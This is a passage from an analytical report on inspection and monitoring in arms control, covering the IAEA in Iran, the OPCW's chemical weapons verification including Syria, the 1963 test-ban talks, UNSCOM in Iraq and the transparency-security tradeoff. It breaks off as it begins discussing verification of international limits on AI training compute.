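A monitoring gap of a few years matters much more than one of a few weeks, as an invented production rate shows. If Iran's workshops could make 100 centrifuges a month, a one-month gap would leave at most about 100 unaccounted for. Iran has used groups of 166 IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, another enrichment site, so 100 would not fill one group. By November 2026, 53 months had passed since inspectors removed the cameras. At the same rate, Iran could have made 5,300 centrifuges in that time, enough for 31 groups. The true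 number may be far lower, particularly if the strikes destroyed workshops, but Iran may also have opened new ones. Recordings made at Isfahan after May 2023 might narrow the range, if they survive and Iran releases them.

Inspectors can count every centrifuge that Iran shows them, but they cannot tell whether any are missing without knowing how many there should be, which only the cameras could have recorded. Swabs would not help much either, because a workshop can make new rotors without handling uranium, so it may leave no particles to find. The agency would have to rely on paperwork, such as records of raw material purchases, which Iran would have had years to prepare.

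The uranium is easier to account for because the agency has a figure to compare with a new count. If inspectors measured the stock and found all 440.9 kg, they could be confident that Iran had not diverted it, even without knowing what had happened to it in the meantime.

If inspectors found only 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombs had destroyed it or buried it under rubble, and this could well be true. Inspectors would have to search damaged tunnels, perhaps for months, to determine whether it had been stolen instead. The 8 kg that the agency never verified adds a smaller doubt, since it would contain about a fifth of a significant quantity.

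The two gaps also make each other worse. A state with 60 per cent enriched uranium still needs centrifuges to enrich it a little further for an efficient bomb. Missing uranium would therefore be less alarming if the IAEA knew that Iran had no centrifuges left, and missing centrifuges would matter less in the short term if it knew where all the uranium was, but at present it can confirm neither.

### Inspection and military targeting

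Iran argues that it cannot safely let inspectors in. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, cites a claim by Iran's mission in Vienna on 18 November that information from inspections could help an enemy choose targets. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Iraq made similar complaints about inspectors in the 1990s.

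The United States gave Iran another argument in the autumn of 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran also made a legal argument in February, when it told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and the threat of more. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that on 19 November Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim.

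The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). On 12 November he assured Iran in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. On the day the bombing began in 2025, he had reminded the board of resolutions that call armed attacks on peaceful nuclear sites a violation of international law. He has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack such sites. Iran wants the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

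These exchanges contain no public evidence that an inspector leaked anything. The Business Times points out that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. That could have happened without a leak, because the agency's ordinary reports are detailed. In November 2022, for example, the IAEA reported how many centrifuges of each model were running at Natanz and Fordow, and the report went routinely to its member states, including the United States.

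Iran's fear is more reasonable for the hidden uranium than for known buildings. In its November 2025 resolution, the board asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's enriched uranium as well as the quantities. His reports also go to the Security Council, where the United States has a permanent seat. If inspectors found the uranium and he did as the board asked, he would be giving its location to a government that has threatened further strikes. A promise of confidentiality does not cover information that the agency is supposed to report.

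The same fear cannot explain the refusals at places like the Tehran research reactor, which inspectors had visited for years and whose location is publicly known. The danger of attack has not always stopped Iran from admitting inspectors, either. In spring 2026 it reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but it still let inspectors in in early June. Iran may be withholding access partly as a bargaining chip, as it did with the sealed recordings.

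Recent events give little support to the argument, made in an editorial in The Jewish Press, that transparency is the best protection against attack. Inspectors were in Iran almost every day when the bombing started in June 2025, and the attacks of February 2026 came when they could not see the uranium at all. A verifier can provide evidence of a prover's compliance, but it can't promise that other governments will accept the evidence or refrain from attacking.

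A compromise would have to give the IAEA the information it needs without revealing what Iran fears to disclose. Under a form of managed access, for instance, inspectors could confirm the quantity of uranium but keep its location out of their reports. The board would have to change its request, and Iran would have to trust the agency to keep the location secret. Grossi has suggested returning to a revised Cairo agreement and has urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency in November that it remained firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions permitted, but that this was not possible while the American president was threatening to attack.

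## Chemical weapons: permanent presence at destruction plants, occasional visits to industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague uses both continuous monitoring and periodic inspection. The 193 member states had to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they owned, and they must accept checks that their civil industry is not making new ones. In 2023, inspectors spent 2,572 inspector days at three American plants that were destroying old weapons and 2,234 on 196 visits to civil sites, according to the OPCW (2024). Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the work went on, but most factories can expect a visit about once in 30 years.

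### Watching a stockpile disappear

Eight states, one of which asked the OPCW not to name it, declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. Destroying the weapons also destroys the evidence of how many there were. If a state declares 10,000 shells, destroys 9,900 and hides 100, inspectors who arrive a month later will find scrap metal and chemical waste, and will have to rely on the plant's own records for the number destroyed.

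Resident inspectors could check, as the work went on, that the plant was receiving the weapons the state had declared and destroying them. They counted the munitions going in and compared the amount of agent, the poison itself, with the declaration. If 1,000 shells should each have held 5 kg and the plant had drained only 4,800 kg, someone would have had to account for the other 200 kg. Agent can leak or harden in old shells, so the shortfall might be innocent. Instruments on the process line recorded what happened to the drained agent, including in areas too dangerous for people to enter.

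The OPCW also tracked what came out of the destruction plants. The plant at Blue Grass in Kentucky broke the agent down into a liquid called hydrolysate, which went to a waste plant in Texas, where the OPCW verified its destruction. Inspectors also visited two American storage depots to confirm that they were empty, because counting the weapons that enter a plant cannot show whether any were left in storage.

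Under the Convention, the state that owned the weapons normally paid for both their destruction and this verification. The INF Treaty instead required the side that sent resident inspectors to pay for their upkeep. Charging the owner probably made it easier for other members to agree to such an expensive method, and it gave the owner a reason to finish the destruction.

The Blue Grass plant destroyed the last American munition on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Some contaminated parts remained, and inspectors visited quarterly in 2024 to check their disposal. The OPCW's work at destruction plants fell to 163 inspector days that year, about 6 per cent of the 2023 figure. Nobody could build a weapon from the remaining waste, so inspectors had little reason to watch it continuously.

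### A visit to a chemical factory

The Convention sorts civil sites by what they make or use. Schedule 1 lists chemicals, such as sarin, that have served as weapons and have few other uses. Schedule 2 chemicals are also dangerous but have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The largest class consists of "other chemical production facilities", which make unscheduled organic chemicals but may have equipment that could produce a weapon. The table uses figures for 2024 from the OPCW (2025).

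| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between visits | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 8 |

Each year governments collect information from companies and send declarations to the OPCW. The British authorities deal with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The OPCW uses a random draw to choose which Schedule 3 and other production sites to inspect, and a site it has already inspected should come up less often.

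For the largest class, the OPCW must give the government at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit can last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Schedule 2 sites get 48 hours' notice, and the limit is 96 hours. Inspectors tour the plant, examine records and compare what they see with the declaration. In India, a government officer must accompany the inspectors to observe their work and clear up any ambiguity, according to a guide from the national authority, NACWC.

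Companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes or the names of their customers. Under managed access, companies can put away unrelated papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It is harder to limit what laboratory analysis reveals, because a sample from a reactor could show the product's full composition. One solution is to test only whether a scheduled chemical is present. Even so, inspectors took no samples at industry sites in 2021 or 2022. In 2024 they took samples in only six of 200 industry inspections and relied on what they could see and read in the rest.

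A factory in the largest class has about a 3 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. If it secretly made chemical weapons for ten years, it would have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit, and the inspectors, who give five days' notice, might still find nothing. For a violation that takes less than a year, the chance of timely detection by routine visits is far below the 20 per cent needed to deter a prover with four times as much to lose as to gain.

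The visits are better at correcting paperwork. In 2024 inspectors recommended fuller declarations after 108 of the 200 inspections and found 11 cases with issues that needed further attention. Errors in declarations led to three more visits, to factories that turned out not to be open to inspection. Paperwork matters because the OPCW has no close equivalent of the IAEA's material accounts. Exporting and importing states' figures for 2023 did not match for 567 of the 807 chemical transfers large enough to declare.

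### Why governments accepted the difference

In 2023, the OPCW used an average of about 857 inspector days at each of the three American destruction plants. Doing the same at all 4,441 factories would take 3.8 million inspector days a year, compared with the 3,530 the OPCW used for all purposes in 2024. Even one ordinary visit to every factory each year would take about 37,000.

Resident inspectors were much easier to place at destruction plants than at chemical factories. There were few destruction plants, each would eventually close, and their owners had already admitted to having the weapons. Inspectors were watching work that the treaty required, and a state giving up its stockpile had less to protect than a company that hoped to sell its product for decades. Chemical factories are permanent, and 80 countries have at least one site open to inspection. A right to watch factories continuously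 would have put trade secrets at risk at thousands of companies, most of which had no connection to weapons.

The danger was also more immediate at a destruction plant. Anyone who diverted a filled shell would have a usable weapon at once, so the breakout time was close to zero. A state using a civil factory would first have to obtain the right ingredients, adapt the equipment and make the agent, and it would need munitions to put it in. This justifies checking industry less often, but not at intervals of 32 years, since a determined state could do all of it in far less time. Cost and commercial secrecy explain that interval better than breakout time does.

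The number of industry visits has also changed for reasons unrelated to risk. The OPCW made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. In 2024 it still made only 200, which was all that its programme and budget provided for.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared sites. A member that has suspicions about any other site in another member state can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state cannot veto. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, as NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* explains, and must do so within 12 hours. By contrast, a state that wants an on-site inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty needs a majority in favour.

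The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it must begin recording all vehicles that leave the site, but it can delay entry for up to 108 hours. With 12 hours' notice, the state can therefore have up to 120 hours before inspectors enter, the same as for a routine visit to an ordinary factory. However, the record of vehicles makes it harder to carry evidence away. The team then has up to 84 hours inside, under managed access. This lets the host cover sensitive equipment, for example, or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random, but the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

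No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations, because a government that considers hiding a weapons plant has to allow for the chance that a foreign intelligence service might find it and inspectors might arrive within days. The OPCW completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001 and still trains its staff for real ones. Its readiness to conduct one was on the agenda of its Executive Council in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

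The other explanation is that requesting an inspection is too risky politically. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, which Iran denied, but never asked for an inspection. A government that makes such a request stakes its reputation on its intelligence and may have to reveal some of it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has removed the evidence, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. It may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser.

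The second explanation fits the record better, because Syria kept and used chemical weapons after joining the treaty and still nobody requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, instead of launching air strikes.

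Governments had other ways to investigate Syria. The OPCW had sent fact-finding missions there, and a 2013 UN Security Council resolution already required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site they had reason to visit. Syria still refused to let in the OPCW team responsible for identifying who had used the weapons, so it might well have refused a challenge inspection too.

The threat of a challenge inspection also becomes less believable the longer nobody requests one. If deterrence requires a 20 per cent chance of discovery, and a challenge inspection would find evidence half the time, a prover must believe there is at least a 40 per cent chance that some government will request one. After 27 years without a request, few provers would put the chance that high.

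### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. Other countries removed its declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

The OPCW knew that something was wrong with Syria's declaration. For instance, its inspectors found traces of a chemical weapon in containers at a plant where Syria said it had never made that substance. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six more agents. Of the 26 gaps and contradictions the OPCW had raised, 19 were still unresolved.

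Inspectors at declared sites could therefore learn that the declaration was false, but not where the missing weapons were. From 2016 the OPCW was supposed to inspect two research sites near Damascus twice a year, with access to every room. Even thorough inspections there could not detect bombs stored on the coast. Syria also refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the wider investigation, which delayed full consultations from April 2021 to October 2023.

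Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors invited the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reported that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its programme out of the declaration. By then the OPCW had a continuous presence in Syria, with rotating staff.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports more than 100 additional suspected locations, about four times as many as Syria declared. Some may prove unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026 and thought at least four might belong in the declaration. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites. Syria later reported another production facility, according to ThePrint. In August inspectors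 verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014, and in early November they identified more suspected equipment, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

Having an office in Damascus does not let inspectors continuously monitor 100 scattered sites. In early 2026 the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a place near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about. Threats also forced the inspectors to leave the country in March, and they resumed their visits only after security improved.

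Finding the hidden sites has depended mainly on sources that the old government controlled. Former weapons experts have given interviews, and the new authorities have handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to a Syrian minister. A larger team at the 26 declared locations would not have had those interviews or documents.

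## Why states limit inspection: the 1963 test-ban talks and Iraq in the 1990s

Syria kept inspectors away from weapons it had promised to declare. A government that is complying with an agreement may also refuse access, because inspectors would learn things unrelated to the agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven, and the talks on a complete ban failed. In the 1990s Iraq kept obstructing UN inspectors even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes.

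### Earthquake or explosion

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed the three governments towards a ban. They could detect each other's atmospheric tests from far away, but an underground test might appear only as a tremor that looked like a small earthquake.

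In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study the problem. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors.

In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections a year. They wanted to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies that they expected about 100 a year. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that inspectors would catch at least one secret test if they picked tremors at random from 100 and always recognised an explosion.

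| Inspections a year | One secret test | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 90 |
| 7 | 7 | 53 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 |

In the earlier example, a prover with four times as much to lose as to gain would be deterred only if the chance of detection was more than 20 per cent. With three inspections a year, such a prover could carry out seven secret tests before the risk passed that level. With seven inspections, it could carry out three. The four disputed inspections therefore mattered most if Moscow was likely to cheat with about four to seven tests a year. Even seven inspections would have been too few to deter it from carrying out just one test, and three would have been enough to deter it from carrying out ten.

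Real inspectors would have done better than this, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors. Better seismometers could also have reduced the number of inspections needed. If they had cut unidentified tremors from 100 to 15, three inspections would have covered the same 20 per cent. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that progress in seismology had already made the American demand look unwarranted. The US government still maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below 5 kilotons.

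### Three inspections or seven

The two sides had once been much further apart. Moscow at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. It later dropped the veto and spoke of about three inspections a year, rejected them altogether in late 1961, and returned to two or three in December 1962. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962), the Soviet ambassador in Washington was optimistic because the two sides now differed only on the number of inspections.

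The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept between two and four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. In Dean's own account, the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet deputy foreign minister suggested two or three. Khrushchev may have thought he was accepting an American offer and then found that the Americans wanted more.

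By April 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, described a Western proposal for about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Setting one total for all seven years would also have made it harder to cheat than under a yearly quota, which could be used up before the year ended.

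The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how inspections would work as well as how many to allow. Khrushchev wanted to confine them to earthquake zones, but Kennedy objected that a tremor where earthquakes were rare would be especially suspicious. They also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations. The Soviet Union had proposed three sites, all outside its most active earthquake zones, so the stations there would have been less useful for identifying earthquakes. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites.

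In a joint letter that April, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the number of inspections was not the only obstacle. Khrushchev wanted to settle the quota before the procedures, and they wanted the reverse. Their order made sense for a verifier, because seven inspections limited to places the host had approved might be less useful than three that could take place anywhere.

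Khrushchev also feared espionage. He told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection wanted "to introduce spies into USSR". In his memoirs he gave another reason, that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors travelled, provided they could confirm they had reached the right place. But Khrushchev had some grounds for suspicion. Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers, and in May 1960 Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Still, a few escorted visits to remote areas would probably have revealed little.

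Kennedy faced opposition at home too. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, argued that the country needed to test in all environments to keep its lead in nuclear weapons. Their testimony could have defeated a treaty in the Senate, and no number of inspections would have answered that objection. Even officials who wanted a ban disagreed about how many inspections were needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. An article in *War on the Rocks* describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

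The difference between three and seven inspections a year was an obstacle, but compromising on the number would probably not have produced a treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to agree on where inspectors could go and what they could do there, and Kennedy would have had to win over the Joint Chiefs.

Instead, the three governments banned the tests they could detect without inspectors. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but not underground. It greatly reduced fallout, but the two superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests, which became routine.

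### The monitoring system of the 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also forbids underground tests. Its negotiators chose a worldwide network of sensors that record all the time, backed by on-site inspections, rather than a yearly quota of inspections for each country. The treaty's Executive Council must vote to approve an on-site inspection before it can take place.

The plan provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, which happens to be the number of control posts the Geneva experts proposed in 1958. Another 11 detect sound waves in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their data to Vienna, and all member states have equal access to the data. By 2023 about 90 per cent of the network was working. In October 2006, when the network was far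 from complete, its seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton.

The sensors have to run continuously because the shock waves from an explosion pass in minutes. Inspectors can come later because an explosion leaves radioactive gases and other traces underground. Up to 40 inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 25 days, then use more intrusive methods, including drilling, for up to 60 more days.

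This arrangement removes much of Khrushchev's difficulty. A seismometer reveals very little about the host's armed forces, and many of the stations that would record a test are in other countries. The council would send inspectors only after data from the sensors or another source gave it a reason to, and the inspectors would search a limited area.

However, nobody can order such an inspection to settle a doubtful case until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and by late 2023 only 35 of them had ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. In the meantime, a preparatory commission runs the sensors that provide continuous monitoring.

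### Cameras in factories and visits to palaces

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq complied, and kept economic sanctions in place. Iraq therefore had to prove its compliance with terms it had not chosen.

UNSCOM combined continuous monitoring with periodic inspection. Inspectors inventoried equipment that could serve both civilian and weapons purposes and tracked each item, according to a progress report (United Nations, 1994). They visited sites regularly and used remote sensors, tags, seals and aerial surveillance. Chemical sensors were in place by April 1994, according to United Nations records. In mid-1994 the commission had 69 staff in Baghdad, 23 in Bahrain and 41 in its chairman's office, according to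 another United Nations report.

Iraq supported the installation of sensors, the tagging of equipment and the construction of a Baghdad monitoring centre linked to the sensors. Late in 1994 the United Nations described Iraq as generally cooperative on these physical arrangements.

But sensors at known factories could not show what Iraq was hiding elsewhere, so inspectors had good reason to search other sites too. Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that these came to light only after President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

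UN inspectors in Iraq wanted to inspect Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him at the time, and anyone who learned how his guards worked could have passed the information to people planning a coup.

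Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams. The CIA also reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the security office or similar sites. Iraq tolerated sensors that ran all year in its factories but resisted visits of a few hours to its president's homes, so it cared more about the place and what inspectors could learn there than about how much of the time it was observed.

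The arrangement collapsed in 1998. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan obtained an agreement on access in Baghdad, but it soon broke down, as the Washington Institute recounts. UNSCOM withdrew, and in December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Iraq then barred the inspectors from returning and cut off their cameras and air sensors. According to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000), the CIA reported that it was difficult to assess Iraq's weapons programmes accurately without access on the ground. The agency thought Iraq might have up to 6,000 hidden chemical weapons.

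### What investigators found after 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, a few months after a new UN team had resumed inspections. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for the banned weapons and found none. It concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Monitoring had therefore coincided with the result the Security Council wanted, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. Iraq did not rebuild its arsenal in the four years without inspectors, while it waited for sanctions to end, which suggests that sanctions restrained it at least as much as monitoring did. The inspectors may still have made sanctions more effective by giving Iraq reason to fear that new weapons would prolong the sanctions.

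Monitoring failed to convince the United States that Iraq had given up banned weapons. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing them. Iraq had been good at hiding things before, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies.

A hypothetical example shows why the loss of access mattered. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that Iraq is cheating at 80 per cent. If inspectors with a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating find nothing, that estimate falls to 29 per cent. If satellites and spies with a 20 per cent chance of detecting it find nothing, the estimate falls only to 76 per cent. Iraq's obstruction also strengthened suspicion, because senior American officials took it as a sign of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts had pointed out that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but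 most officials did not realise how serious the regime's concern for its own security was.

### Too little access to detect cheating, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman ask why states rarely agree to avoid arms races and wars, even though both sides could gain from doing so. They point to the transparency-security tradeoff introduced earlier, in which the same access that proves compliance can also help an enemy. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, since without this tradeoff a state could let the other side look around until it was satisfied.

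In the model, a prover may try to build a new weapon, and a verifier may respond by attacking or building more weapons itself. The following example uses invented figures and leaves out the model's discount for later gains. Suppose an agreement gives the two sides 100 points to share. Without one, the verifier gets 50, the prover gets 40, and the conflict wastes 10. A secret attempt to build the weapon takes 1 point from the prover and has a one in five chance of succeeding. Success would raise the prover's 40 points to 80.

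The verifier can reward compliance with at most the 10 points that the agreement saves. The prover loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the verifier detects it. The attempt uses up 1 point and has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 40, so it is worth 7 points on average. The prover is deterred only if its chance of losing the 10 points is at least 70 per cent. Since 20 per cent of attempts succeed, the verifier must detect at least 62.5 per cent of the failed ones. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

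The agreement must also be safe for the prover, which is the security requirement. If the prover shut the inspectors out and then tried to build the weapon, it could expect about 47 points, the 40 it would have without an agreement plus 7 from the attempt. The agreement has to give it at least that much, which leaves no more than 53 for the verifier. If inspectors learn so much that the verifier could get more than 53 by attacking, the verifier will prefer to attack. The prover can foresee this, so it will refuse access.

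| What the verifier can see | Chance of detecting a failed attempt | Verifier's points if it attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 20% | 50 | The prover cheats |
| Factories as well | 50% | 51 | The prover cheats |
| Palaces and guards as well | 75% | 60 | The verifier attacks |

No level of access in the table satisfies both requirements, so the two sides cannot reach an agreement even though both would benefit from one. Coe and Vaynman find that if access revealed nothing useful for a war, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The verifier could ask for more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and detection would never have to be perfect.

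That result depends on the assumption that enough access would make detection practically certain. Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site continuously, and that the Iraq Survey Group did establish the truth at a modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country after Saddam's government had fallen, and inspectors who needed that government's permission might never have become as certain.

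### How well the argument fits the two cases

Iraq fits this explanation closely. Satellites and spies could not reassure Washington, and the sites where inspections might have done so were the ones where access was most dangerous to Saddam. Coe and Vaynman cite Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports the common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and that much evidence contradicts it.

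An agreement also requires a verifier that would be satisfied with compliance, and the Iraqi case is weaker because the United States may not have been. Coe and Vaynman assume that the United States imposed sanctions and invaded largely to end Iraq's weapons programmes. If it wanted to remove Saddam anyway, giving inspectors complete access might only have made that easier, and no inspection design could have prevented the war.

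The test-ban talks fit the argument more loosely. The three governments could detect atmospheric tests without inspectors and agreed to ban them. For underground tests, the fewest inspections that Washington would accept exceeded the most that Moscow would allow. But the American minimum fell from about 20 to seven, and the Soviet maximum went from three to none and back. These limits moved too much to have depended only on seismology and military secrets. The Joint Chiefs' wish to continue testing also falls outside the argument, because it was an objection to the ban itself.

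Governments can also overestimate what inspectors would reveal. In the 1980s Soviet leaders came to believe that their military had resisted inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Their view that inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly change the balance of power helped make the INF Treaty possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expected the other side to deceive them may then risk an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings may prefer one with light monitoring.

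### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

The tradeoff is worse when a weapon is difficult to tell from a civilian product. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Inspection might have solved the problem, but the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.

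Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how this overlap affects cooperation between states, considering how easily others can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. An inspector has to look closely to learn what the fermenter makes, and so sees much that has nothing to do with weapons.

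This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent international verification system, although disputes over export controls and defensive research also played a part. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, written by a former UNSCOM inspector, Iraq is the only country where international monitors have checked for biological weapons. The UN imposed that monitoring on a defeated state, so it is weak evidence that other states would volunteer for it.

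Instruments can ease the tradeoff by measuring only what the verifier needs to know. In the early 1980s the United States proposed INF inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk later let inspectors recognise a banned missile without learning the technical details of the permitted ones. In the invented example above, an agreement would be possible with a sensor that gave a 75 per cent chance of detection but raised the value of an attack only to 51 points.

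Another remedy is a neutral monitor that reports only whether the prover is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but the CIA infiltrated its teams. Iran's complaints about the IAEA reflect a similar distrust of the monitor's neutrality. A prover therefore needs a way to check for itself what the monitor has collected, kept and passed on.

Even a narrow measurement may reveal more than its designers intended. The War on the Rocks article on limits to AI computing warns that a rival could combine harmless-looking compliance data with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption. The rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better software, so a prover that agrees to continuous monitoring cannot know how much the data will eventually reveal.

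## AI data centres: proposals for constant recording and occasional checks

The same chips can train an AI system and run finished systems for millions of users. Telling training from use requires a close look at work that is mostly legal and often secret. Researchers have nevertheless drafted agreements that would depend on making this distinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. They make verification a key part of the plan because they expect little trust between the members.

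A simple rule of this kind might forbid anyone from starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without declaring it first. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, known as its weights. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimated that training the most powerful models of the time had taken about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of this limit.

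### How long a forbidden run takes

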